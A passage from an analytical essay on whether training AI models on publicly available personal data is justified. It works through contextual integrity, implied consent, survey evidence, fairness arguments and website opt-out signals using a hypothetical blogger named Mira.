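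The argument works for passers-by because each of them sees very little and soon forgets it. Nissenbaum imagines a man whom four strangers notice on the same day. One sees his clothes, another watches him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and the last sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. A company that permanently stores all four observations knows a good deal about him, although he did everything in public.

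She also argues that norms apply to every kind of information. People tell doctors about their symptoms and banks about their income without feeling any loss of privacy, but they resent a shop assistant who asks for their address when they pay cash. An address is hardly intimate, but the shop doesn't need it. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, a woman is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality from her family and colleagues in Sacramento. The woman marches in public streets, but this hardly entitles someone to confront her about it at work.

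In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) developed these observations into a theory. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life has its own standards for distributing goods, so that money, for example, should not buy political office. Information likewise has different rules in medicine, friendship and commerce. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) argues that people mostly want information to flow appropriately, and that the right to privacy is not a right to control information about oneself or to restrict access to it. On this theory, a developer does nothing wrong merely by copying a page about someone.

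### The five parameters

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of personal information by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from one party to another

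Contextual integrity identifies senders and recipients by their social roles, so it matters whether the person who receives a diagnosis is acting as a doctor or an employer. The transmission principle, the least familiar of the framework's five parameters, is the condition under which information passes. Information can pass in confidence, for payment, under a warrant or on condition that the other party shares something too. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because people can see a passer-by who is looking at them but cannot see who is watching through a camera. This is her reply to defenders of the cameras, who say that any passer-by could see the same people.

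The subject's consent is one transmission principle among many. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that notice and consent cannot work well because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She wanted each context to have substantive rules on what websites may collect and pass on.

"Publicly available" is not one of the parameters of contextual integrity. At most, it describes the recipients of one flow (anyone) and its transmission principle (no permission needed). People who argue that public availability licenses training apply this description of how readers get a page to what a company does with it next. In her lecture slides *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) likens this attitude towards scraping to taking things from an unlocked house.

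### The two-stage test

In the first stage, an analyst describes the new flow by all five parameters and compares it with the established norm. If a parameter has changed in a way the norm does not allow, there is a presumption against the new practice.

In the second stage, which can overturn the presumption, the analyst considers who gains and who loses, then wider ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and finally the purposes of the context itself. Nissenbaum regards the last of these three layers as the theory's distinctive contribution. In medicine, for example, patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The purposes of medicine can also count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

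Contextual integrity lets regulators judge what people can reasonably expect without relying on platforms' notices. A platform's warning to users about scraping changes the transmission principle, but the recipient is still new, and the practice must still pass the second stage.

Most of Nissenbaum's own examples involve cameras, public records and databases, so applying the test to training takes some interpretation. For two of Mira's items, the first stage might look like this:

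| Parameter | Illness post, blog readers | Illness post, training set | Podcast, listeners | Podcast, voice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mira | Mira | Mira | Mira |
| Sender | Mira | A crawler or web archive | Mira | Whoever scraped the recordings |
| Recipient | People who visit her site | A company building a general product | People who play the show | A company building a voice generator, then its users |
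| Information type | Her account of being ill | The same account | What she says, in her voice | Measurable features of her voice |
| Transmission principle | Free to read while she leaves it up | Copied by machine and kept even if she deletes it | Free to play, in episodes she edited | Kept and used to produce speech she never recorded |

### The illness post

When Mira's post enters a training set, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change. Changes to these three parameters create a presumption against the flow, but not a strong one. Search engines have copied blogs by machine for decades, and most bloggers welcome it because it brings them readers. The established norm for an open blog therefore allows some copying by companies.

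Training differs from indexing mainly in what the company does with its copy, and use is not one of the five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add it, and in 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". Without it, an analyst has to treat a company that builds an index and a company that builds a model as different kinds of recipient. This is reasonable, but the verdict then depends partly on how finely the analyst describes the recipients' roles.

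In the second stage, Mira gains nothing directly. The developer gains almost nothing from her post alone, but it gains from having many like it, and so do patients who later ask the model what the illness is like. Her risks are modest if the model is unlikely to repeat the post or connect it with her name.

It is harder to assess how training affects the purposes of the context. People often write about an illness so that others who have it know what to expect and feel less alone. A model that passes on what they learned could serve that purpose. But if they write less openly or move to closed groups because companies train on their posts, training damages the exchange it draws on. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

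Using the post therefore fails the test, but only tentatively, and good safeguards could change that. A service that let users look up named people's health would clearly fail, because its recipients would include employers and insurers, and the norms for health information exist largely to keep it from them.

### The podcast

The podcast case is stronger because the type of information also changes. Hearing Mira's voice does not enable a listener to speak in it. The voice model's developer extracts the features that make her voice recognisable and lets anyone with access to the model use them.

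Some speech models learn from thousands of speakers and cannot reproduce any one of them. Training such a model on the podcast raises much the same questions as the illness post. A model that can imitate Mira's voice fails the second stage more clearly, because it exposes her to fraud and lost work, while another voice would serve most users just as well. It also undermines a purpose of podcasting, since listeners rely on the host having said what they hear. Unless she agreed to it, the test weighs strongly against this flow.

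However, contextual integrity covers only part of what is wrong with imitation. It concerns information about people, and an invented episode in Mira's voice may contain no information about her. The theory can explain why the developer should not extract and distribute her vocal features, but it explains less well why someone who holds them legitimately should not use them to make her appear to say things she never said.

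### The data chain

Nissenbaum's 2019 article is partly a criticism of her own theory. She describes a "data food chain", in which analysts derive more revealing data from less revealing data. In an old example, a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Later a guest says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark identifies the murderer on its own, but anyone who hears both knows who it is. The American retailer Target made similar inferences on a large scale, using shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant.

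Nissenbaum rejects companies' usual reply that they may draw whatever conclusions they like from data they held legitimately. A customer who accepts that a shop knows what she bought has not accepted that it knows she is pregnant, and the norms for knowing her purchases do not carry over to knowing about her pregnancy. Nissenbaum compares the companies' reply to defending a fertiliser bomb because each ingredient is harmless. The US government responded to such bombs by proposing to register people who bought large amounts of ammonium nitrate, and she thinks it can likewise make sense to restrict ordinary data because of what it reveals. On this view, a company that infers Mira's illness from her low-salt recipes creates a new flow of health information, which the norms for recipes do not cover.

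This part of the argument extends the theory, but inference also creates a problem for it. The theory's norms apply to types of information, so if software can infer a diagnosis from recipes or a name from a writing style, a rule about one type no longer controls what a recipient learns. Nissenbaum and several computer scientists have been working on a further concept, "origin", because information type alone may not give enough protection.

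The second difficulty concerns what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, motion-sensor signals and raw GPS coordinates. People have norms about who may know that they visited a clinic, but none about who may receive a pair of coordinates. Temperature, light and motion readings can show where people are in a building, but one manufacturer of smart lighting and heating systems told her that privacy had nothing to do with its product because it recorded only those readings.

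A model's weights raise a similar problem. Training turns Mira's post into tiny adjustments to billions of numbers. None of these numbers means anything alone, and no social norm governs who may receive one. The post regains its meaning only if someone gets the model to reveal it. An analyst can apply the test when a developer collects the post and when the model produces output, but the test offers little guidance when a company publishes the weights in between.

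The third problem is scale. Nissenbaum once believed that people could protect privacy well enough by examining information flows one at a time, but she now thinks there are far too many of them. Training sets with trillions of tokens are an extreme case. She doesn't offer a complete remedy, but her principles would require companies to disclose what they derive from data, answer for it, and prove that the results cause no harm and meet people's expectations.

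### When there is no settled norm

The first stage of the test requires an established norm, and there may not be one for training. Nissenbaum accepts that analysts sometimes cannot find a suitable norm, and says they can then describe the flow and go straight to the second stage. She adds that other theories that rely on social norms handle such cases no better. But without a norm there is no presumption, so the judgment depends entirely on weighing interests, values and purposes.

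Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, doubts in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that this weighing produces reliable answers. He points out that Nissenbaum does not rank her values, which include freedom, wealth, efficiency, security and democracy. He quotes the sociologist James Rule, who thinks that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and disagree. Diamantis concludes that there may be no clear-cut violations under the theory.

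That goes too far, because a company that sells copies of Mira's voice without her agreement fails the test under almost any reasonable ranking of those values. But his criticism applies to most of the material in a training set, which is more like her recipes than her voice.

Analysts can also look for an older context that resembles the new one. Nissenbaum has compared search engines to public libraries, which keep their readers' records confidential. Diamantis replies that he had to show his driving licence when he took his son to get a library card. By the same analogy, Google could demand identification before every search. Whether a developer needs Mira's permission to train on her blog may also depend on the analogy, since a student can learn from the blog without asking but the editor of an anthology needs her permission to include it.

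### Who sets the norms

Nissenbaum admits that the presumption in favour of established norms is conservative. She defends it by arguing that such norms usually represent a compromise between many interests. Critics could reply that these norms are just as likely to represent the interests of the powerful. She accepts this possibility and hopes that the second stage will expose such cases.

For AI training, the more serious worry is that the presumption will soon favour the companies, because scraping becomes the established norm if developers do it for long enough. Diamantis argues that companies could bring this about deliberately by changing their practices so gradually that no single step provokes a complaint. He also thinks that judges' mistakes would have unequal effects. A company can alter a detail and try again after a court wrongly bans a practice, but if the court wrongly permits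 it, people get used to it, which shifts the norm that later courts start from.

Something similar has already happened under the GDPR, where the court in Cologne used the date Meta had first planned to start training to decide when users could expect training on their posts. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a talk that raised the same concern at the 2025 PrivaCI symposium, an annual meeting on contextual integrity. The speaker, Bilgesu Sumer, argued that large technology companies have led people to expect violations of their privacy.

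Nissenbaum anticipated the problem in 1998. She wrote that if norms were mere conventions, people would get used to surveillance and stop objecting, so at least some norms must protect something of independent value. She raised the problem again in her 2010 book, writing that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". Diamantis quotes this passage and says that proponents of the theory have not answered the problem.

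Her later work contains a partial answer. Flows must conform to legitimate norms, and an established norm can itself fail the second stage. A company that announces a practice changes what people predict it will do, but does not make the practice fairer or better suited to the context's purposes. This seems right as an ethical argument, but it helps less in court, where someone first has to notice the change and sue, and where the company can afford better lawyers to argue about what the context is for.

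Diamantis mainly criticizes contextual integrity as a legal rule, and he concedes that every alternative may be worse. He suggests three changes: taking the perspective of one party, such as the person whose data it is; ranking the values; and banning some practices even if people get used to them. He doubts that the revised theory would still be contextual integrity.

Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin offered a version of the last idea at the symposium. Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider report that the three would treat a flow as unjust if it pushed anyone below a minimum level of any of ten basic human capabilities, such as bodily health. They believe this is compatible with the theory because Walzer came to accept some universal minimum standards. A fixed minimum would protect people from gradual changes in what society accepts, but most training on ordinary web pages would probably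 not breach it.

### Overlapping contexts

The context of Mira's blog is hard to define because her friends read it for news, strangers for recipes and patients for comfort, and it may also bring customers to her business. Diamantis finds the same difficulty with Google. The company, its users, its advertisers and the owners of the websites it lists would each describe the context differently, and each would be partly right. Several speakers at the PrivaCI symposium thought that AI and online platforms make contexts even less stable.

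Nissenbaum replies that a context is defined by roles, activities and purposes rather than by place, so two posts on the same site can belong to different contexts. On Mira's blog, for example, the norms for the illness post may differ from those for a soup recipe. But a crawler copies both posts together, and the developer's cleaning software may remove the surrounding material that shows how they differ.

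Filters for names and phone numbers cannot make up for this. Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* discusses a 2022 paper in which Hannah Brown and colleagues used Nissenbaum's theory to assess privacy techniques for language models. They argue that those techniques wrongly assume that private information is easy to identify and separate from the rest. Whether a sentence is private depends on where it appears and who reads it. They conclude that a model that preserved privacy would never reveal information outside the context its author expected, and that this would require a deep understanding of context.

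### Orrù's mixed approach

Orrù combines contextual integrity with the German legal scholar Marion Albers's distinction between data and information. Data are recorded signs, such as the pixels in a photograph. Information is what someone learns from them in a particular setting. A person who posts a picture from a party wants to tell people that she was there, but software can also extract the geometry of her face from the same pixels, which she did not mean to share.

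Orrù treats a change of context as a warning that a privacy violation is likely. Anyone who wants to reuse the data must then show convincingly that the new use fits the norms of the original context. Judging this means comparing what the person meant to convey with what the new user extracts.

A language-model developer could make a decent case for training on Mira's recipes, because the model would mostly learn cooking and ordinary English from them, roughly what any reader learns. The developer would struggle to justify inferring her illness from the recipes. A company would also struggle to justify extracting her vocal features from the podcast, since she recorded it to tell people about food.

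This approach puts the burden of proof on the party that knows what it did with the data, which matters because people like Mira usually cannot find out. It does not fully answer Diamantis, because companies that can afford expensive lawyers are also good at meeting that burden. A developer also cannot justify billions of pages one by one, so in practice it would have to argue about categories such as recipe blogs or patients' forums.

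Orrù also wants legislators to help change contextual norms, partly in answer to the charge that contextual integrity is conservative. Her example is the GDPR, which she thinks has improved norms despite its limitations. But India's Parliament has also legislated on public data, and its law exempts whatever people publish about themselves, regardless of what a company extracts from it. If legislation can create norms, that exemption is a norm too, and Orrù would need something like the second stage of Nissenbaum's test to criticise it.

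### Does the theory condemn all training on public data?

Contextual integrity does not imply that all training on public data is wrong. Nissenbaum says in her 2010 book, in a passage Diamantis quotes, that it does not support general verdicts on families of technologies. Its verdicts apply to flows of information, and a single training run combines many. An encyclopedia article about volcanoes contains hardly any personal information. Most of Mira's recipes also contain little, and she wrote them for strangers to use.

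Other flows are much harder to defend. The law required Mira's business details to be online so that customers could check whom they were dealing with, and training a chatbot doesn't serve that purpose. The child in the hospital photograph never chose to share anything, and whoever uploaded the picture probably meant it for a small audience. If a model connected Mira's name to the question about debt she posted under a pseudonym, anyone who asked could learn what she had told the people advising her.

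On the most plausible reading, the theory permits training but rules out indiscriminate scraping, because a company that copies everything it can reach has not considered whether any of those flows is appropriate. A developer could object that this in effect forbids training, since it cannot separate appropriate from inappropriate flows in a scrape of billions of pages. The objection is partly right, because no filter will catch everything. But the second stage takes benefits into account, so it could excuse what remains after a serious effort to remove the worst material, and is much less likely to excuse a developer that made no effort. Developers can leave out whole categories of source, such as patients' forums and public registers, and test what their models reveal about people.

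## Is publishing something a form of consent to training on it?

The most direct moral defence of the licence argument is that people who publish something consent to what others then do with it. Hardly anyone thinks that publishing is explicit consent to training, so the consent would have to be implied, as when a passenger agrees to pay the fare by getting into a taxi. Implied consent is real consent, but it covers only some of what others might do.

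### How far consent reaches

Philosophers use the term "scope" for the set of acts that a given consent permits, as Ichikawa (2022) explains in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, a review of a book by Tom Dougherty. If Mira lets a neighbour into her kitchen to borrow a pan, he may open the cupboards but not read her letters, even though she never mentioned the letters. Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of consent.

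The scope of Mira's consent could depend on what she intends. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter by Dougherty, gives the main reason for this view, which is that controlling whether you consent is worth little unless you also control what you consent to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is simply an attitude, which a person can have without telling anyone. Others think that consent covers only what the two people successfully communicate. According to Zeringue's (2021) summary of the book, Dougherty himself concludes that scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret the consent.

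If Mira's intention sets the limit of her consent, she consented to training only if she meant to allow it, or meant to let anyone do anything with her posts. Some people mean that, such as programmers who release their code for any use, but an ordinary blogger probably has no such intention. If successful communication sets the limit, Mira didn't consent, because she and the developer never communicated about training.

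Dougherty's view is the most helpful to developers, because it lets a person's conduct convey permission that she did not privately mean to give. An open page is good evidence that strangers may read it, but a developer who relies on that evidence also has to consider evidence against permission, such as a site's terms or a copyright notice. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee and Hong (2025) found that 60% of the samples from the 50 largest source domains in CommonPool, the image dataset described earlier, came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. They also estimated that at least 122 million samples, about 1% of the collection, carry some sign of a copyright notice.

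Site operators write those terms, and some of them want to sell the data themselves, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of what the people who uploaded the pictures wanted. Still, a developer cannot treat a public page as permission while ignoring a refusal on the same site.

### Posts older than generative models

Suppose Mira published 200 of her 300 posts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She may not have expected those 200 to be used for AI training. *Surrendering to Powerlesness* (Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Latin American Instagram users about Meta's plan to train on posts like theirs. Participants asked whether accepting Instagram's terms in 2011 meant accepting every later change. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), argued in a letter to Meta that people who had shared their data earlier could not reasonably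 have expected AI training.

Consent can cover uses that nobody foresaw. Someone who gives her family's letters to an archive "for any research" permits methods that no historian has yet invented. But she gave a general permission, which someone who posts a recipe on a blog normally does not.

Leaving her old posts up now that she knows about training does not show that Mira agrees to it either, though a developer might argue that it does. A cyclist who leaves her bicycle outside a station where she knows thieves operate has not consented to its theft.

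For newer posts, a developer could ask for consent. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that even express consent would be doubtful, because nobody can predict how elements of a writer's style will appear in a model's output. That standard is too high. A novelist cannot predict what readers will do with her book, yet she can validly agree to publish it. Mira could agree to the training of a general model if she understood roughly what that involves, but her agreement would not extend to a product that imitates her.

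Solove and Hartzog have a more practical objection in *The Great Scrape*. If the law required consent, websites would collect it with an "accept" button and sell the data, and the people concerned would have no say in the deal. As an alternative, *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which users and non-users would decide together whether a company may train on a platform's pictures. Non-users are included because they appear in other people's photographs. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the assembly refuses permission for old images but might consider newer ones. An assembly would give the public a say, but it could still outvote an individual such as Mira.

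Asking each person for consent is impractical for a web scrape but possible for a small dataset. *FicSim* (2025), a collection of fan fiction for testing how well software judges similarity between stories, wrote to each author separately. It let them withdraw later and promised not to train models on their stories.

### What people say they accept

Survey evidence gives little sign that people who post publicly are content with AI training on their posts. noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany after Meta had started training on public posts. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI, and 27% had not heard of the plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered seeing the notification in the app. noyb was threatening to sue Meta at the time, which is a reason for some caution. The 7% figure also does not mean that the other 93% objected,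 since some may have been indifferent.

The Canadian privacy regulator has less of a stake in the answer. For the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,500 people in February and March 2025, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 88% were at least somewhat concerned about the use of their personal information to train AI systems, including 42% who were extremely concerned, and 11% were not concerned. But 92% were concerned about companies selling or sharing their information, and 91% about marketing profiles, so much of the worry about training may be general unease about data. The question about training also covered personal information that people had never published.

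*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone obtained their chatbot conversations. The scenarios varied seven features at random, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked for consent. Consent and anonymisation changed how acceptable people found a scenario, while the recipient and the purpose did not. Training future models was one of the eight purposes, so these users seem to have minded not being asked more than they minded training in particular. The result is some evidence against contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters. The study only covered chatbot conversations, and people may well be more relaxed about posts they have already made public.

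Gómez Ortega and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers about AI training on their own Instagram posts, though a sample like this cannot represent the public. Sixteen had not known about Meta's plan to train on such posts. Participants with public accounts were more comfortable with others seeing their posts, but not necessarily with training on them. One said she felt violated, "although my profile is public, so it is a contradiction". How acceptable participants found training depended on how identifiable, private and specific a post was, and on how much work had gone into it.

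*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes someone much like Mira, a woman who realised that her publicly available research blogs had become training data and that she had no say in it. The paper calls such people "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data if informed and given the choice.

These attitudes count against implied consent. If consent is an attitude, many people have not given it, and if it depends on evidence, the surveys are part of that evidence. A developer who knows the results therefore cannot simply presume that a blogger agrees.

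People who complain about training and then keep posting have not necessarily agreed to it. Defenders of training sometimes answer that this behaviour is more informative than the complaints, and it does show that many people value a platform more than they mind the training. But people may also put up with training because they have no good alternative. One of the Instagram users compared Meta to a small boat in a storm, which you board because you would otherwise drown.

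However, the surveys can show only whether people agreed to training, not whether training without their agreement wrongs them. Restaurant owners dislike bad reviews, but critics do not need their permission to publish them. And if Mira has any rights here, a majority in favour of training could not give them away.

### Is training like reading?

Nobody needs Mira's consent to read her blog and learn from it, so developers have a better argument if training is a kind of reading. *The Great Scrape* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describing scraping as "simply machine-automated web browsing". The think tank ITIF says that models learn statistical relationships between words.

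Much of the analogy holds. Mira learned to cook from other people's recipes and to write from other people's prose, and she owes none of them a fee. Facts and common turns of phrase have to be free to use, or nobody could write. A general model takes very little from any one blog, often less than an attentive reader would.

Commercial use alone does not invalidate the analogy. A chef can read Mira's blog, open a restaurant and grow rich without wronging her. Copying is a bigger difference, since the developer, unlike the chef, keeps the whole page.

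Solove and Hartzog's main argument is about scale. They argue that scraping is so cheap and automatic that it creates a different kind of risk from copying by hand. Clearview, their example, could never have built its face database manually. The argument is convincing for Clearview because its product identifies individuals. It needs more support for language models, since training on a million recipe blogs instead of ten does not obviously wrong any of the bloggers.

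Scale matters if it removes a limit people relied on. The chef can serve only one town, and he may recommend the blog to his customers. A model can answer every cook who would otherwise have visited Mira's site. She accepted competition from people who had to spend years learning, which is much easier to tolerate than competition from a system that can serve all her readers at once.

Human learning deserves so much freedom because people could not think for themselves or take part in public life if they needed permission to read. A company that assembles a dataset does not itself need this freedom for those reasons. It can point to its users, who want to learn, but the argument then becomes one about public benefit.

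### Open knowledge and fair return

ITIF describes the open web as a "digital commons", a shared pool of knowledge that benefits everyone. Developers use it to teach models language, and they use public statistics and scientific databases to check whether models' answers are correct. ITIF warns that restrictive countries could come to depend on AI from elsewhere. It cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which lists 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. ITIF accepts that access to data is at most one cause of that gap. Investment and computing power are others, so the comparison is weak evidence about privacy law.

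Critics of scraping accept much of the general argument. Solove and Hartzog oppose a total ban because search engines, journalists and researchers all scrape, and because a ban would favour large platforms, which already hold their users' data. They add that blocking scrapers in Europe alone could skew models towards American material. *The two sides of web scraping*, a post by the European digital rights network EDRi, gives examples of scraping that EDRi wants to protect, such as the research group AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram's algorithm.

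Investigators who scrape Instagram to expose how it works are examining a powerful company, and the value of their work doesn't justify collecting a patient's diary. Most of the benefits of open knowledge also come from reference works, government data and the variety of ordinary language, and a developer could keep nearly all of that while leaving out the most sensitive sources.

EDRi objects that training gives nothing back. Website owners tolerate search engines because they bring visitors, while a chatbot answers people directly with what it learned from the site. Some chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, but they generally cannot credit the sources they learned from in training. *The Great Scrape* makes the same complaint and concludes that scraping for purposes other than search benefits only the scrapers. That conclusion is too strong, because millions of people,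 possibly including Mira, use the resulting models.

It is often fair to benefit from other people's work without paying for it, as Mira did with other cooks. It is more clearly unfair when a company uses people's work to build a product that replaces them. Loakman and Lin's survey found that the public was far more opposed than AI practitioners to training without consent. They suggest this may be partly because practitioners stand to gain in pay and career progress from easier access to data, while members of the public see companies profit from uncompensated work and worry about their own jobs. They also speculate that people would more readily license their work to models that anyone can use for free.

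If the objection is about fairness, paying people could resolve it without their consent. Payment would not help the child in the hospital photograph, who did no work and has lost privacy rather than income.

Solove and Hartzog would let companies scrape personal data only if they first showed that doing so serves the public interest. Companies could still profit, but the law would impose safeguards against harm and exploitation and give the people affected fair representation in the decisions. The public-interest requirement is the right test of the commons argument because it depends on whether anyone beyond the company benefits. It would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, though, because the developer could claim almost any public benefit.

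### Does training harm anyone by itself?

Finally, ITIF argues that training does no harm until a model produces something harmful, so governments should regulate outputs. It considers rules about training data hard to enforce and based on a misunderstanding of the technology, because models do not store documents in retrievable form and developers can hardly remove one person's influence after training. ITIF wants governments to prohibit AI systems from disclosing non-public personal information and to treat such disclosures like any other data leak.

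Much of this is sensible. If a model learned some grammar from Mira's soup recipes and never produces anything about her, it is hard to say what she has lost. A person can be wronged without being harmed, as when a stranger secretly reads someone's diary and puts it back. But the diary was private, so anyone who says that training on a public page is also a harmless wrong has to explain which right it violates.

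The main reply is that combining pages can cause a harm that none of them would cause alone. One page might give Mira's street, another might show her front door, and a third might mention the week of her holiday. A burglar with all three could work out which house is hers and when it will be empty. Permission to read each page therefore doesn't imply permission to compile them.

*The Great Scrape* discusses a 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument. Journalists had asked for the FBI's compiled criminal records on individuals, and the Court rejected their claim that nobody had a privacy interest in the records because the information was already public. It saw "a vast difference" between records scattered through courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary.

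A developer can answer that a training set is not a file on anyone, because nobody sorts its trillions of tokens by person, whereas the FBI's summaries had names on them. That reply is fair when applied to most people but weaker for those who write a lot, since models can recognise some of them from a single text without searching the web. ITIF itself acknowledges that AI agents could assemble detailed profiles from public and semi-private sources.

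The proposed rule would not prevent such profiles, because it protects only non-public information and every fact in a profile might be public. It would also let a model repeat Mira's post about her illness to an employer who typed in her name. An outputs-only policy would need to cover what a system reveals by connecting public facts or moving them into new contexts, which means abandoning the idea that public information is free to use.

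Even a better rule about outputs would come too late in some cases. Someone can steal or share a training set before any model produces any output, and a developer that publishes its model's weights loses control of what other people generate with it. The difficulty of removing data after training, which ITIF cites as an argument against regulating inputs, is a good reason to filter the data beforehand. Solove and Hartzog likewise think the law can often intervene best when data is scraped, before it spreads.

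ITIF partly concedes this in its recommendations. It proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who respect machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal information before training and describe in general terms the data they used. All three conditions concern inputs, so in practice the disagreement with ITIF is mostly about how strict such conditions should be and whether they should be compulsory.

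Mira has little reason to complain if a general model learned some English from her recipes, even the 200 she posted before ChatGPT existed. She never agreed to that, but she never agreed to the chef reading them either. She has a better case for keeping her illness post out of the training set, because it adds almost nothing to the model and the model could one day reproduce it beside her name.

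## Can opt-outs, licences or deletion give people control over training?

Mira has little to lose from training on her recipes, but she would like to keep her illness post out of the training data. She could post a refusal on her website, send an objection to a particular company, or ask for the post's removal after training. Under a licence she would be paid for the use, though some schemes would not let her refuse it.

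### Refusals on a website

The oldest tool is the robots.txt file, which dates from 1994 and gives instructions to each crawler by name. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot and Common Crawl's is CCBot, so a site owner who wants to refuse both must list each one and keep adding new crawlers. As *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, owners who have never heard of a bot can't block it without blocking every bot.

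In the EU, such a refusal can have legal force under copyright law. A 2019 directive lets anyone mine text and data from lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect the reservation. This protects Mira as an author and is separate from her GDPR right to object to the use of data about her.

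The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has spent almost two years developing a better signal. Its AI Preferences group wants a shared vocabulary that would let a site refuse a use, such as training, without naming each company's crawler. According to notes from a March 2026 IETF meeting, an earlier attempt to finish the drafts failed to reach consensus, and the group does not plan any technical enforcement. The August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has nearly agreed on definitions of training and search, but still disagrees about how to treat a finished model looking up a page to answer a question.

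On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It keeps the robots.txt format but replaces the crawler's name with the name of a purpose. With a few lines, a site owner could then refuse training by every company that recognises the signal. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit one. But Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to support it by 2027, and Cooper thinks this could make it the standard in practice, whatever the working group decides.

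The companies will apply the signal differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also stop Gemini from using a page to support its answers. A blogger who refuses training could therefore lose readers who would have found her through Gemini. Microsoft treats two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a refusal of AI use, but will stop on 1 March 2027. Owners who rely on those tags will lose their opt-out unless they switch to the new signal.

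Robots.txt works by page address, so Mira could refuse training on the illness post and leave her recipes open. But the file is public, so a line listing that post would draw attention to it.

### How many sites refuse

In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million reachable Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites from Common Crawl's records (*Who sets the consent signal*, 2026). The share of sites that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

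The true rates are probably higher, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely appears in Common Crawl's records. Lawenda therefore also drew a random sample from the full Slovak register of domains. The rate in that sample was 4.30%, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, so the list missed about a third of the refusals. The gap in the other four countries is unknown because their registries do not publish full lists of domains.

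Larger sites opt out much more often. In Lawenda's data, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checks block CCBot. Since large sites hold more material, opt-outs affect a larger share of the data than of the sites. Of the items from the 50 largest source domains in Lee and Hong's CommonPool sample, about 47% came from sites that bar GPTBot completely. OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023, four months after CommonPool's release, so those opt-outs came too late to affect that dataset.

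Lawenda also compared the files with templates that web platforms supply, to work out who had set each refusal. On the Czech list, 78% of refusals came from the template of the e-commerce platform Shoptet, which had apparently added a line refusing training to its customers' sites between August and September 2026. Shop owners can change this line. On platforms that refuse training by default, 60 to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch it on. On one of these, the website builder Squarespace, the figure is 0.19%.

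If Mira's blog runs on a hosted platform, whether it is opted out of training probably depends on the platform's default setting, unless she is one of the few who change it. A low opt-out rate is poor evidence that blog owners agree to training. Some may want AI tools to mention them, but many have probably never seen the setting.

### Whether crawlers obey

The best-known training crawlers seem to obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, respected the file when they visited the researchers' websites. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers, 20 of which never fetched robots.txt.

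Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tracked 130 self-identified bots over 40 days on 36 websites that their university manages. On one busy site they tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt and found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI bots complied more than search engine crawlers but less than the bots that marketing firms use to study search rankings. Some violations may have come from impostors, since any scraper can use the name of a respectable bot.

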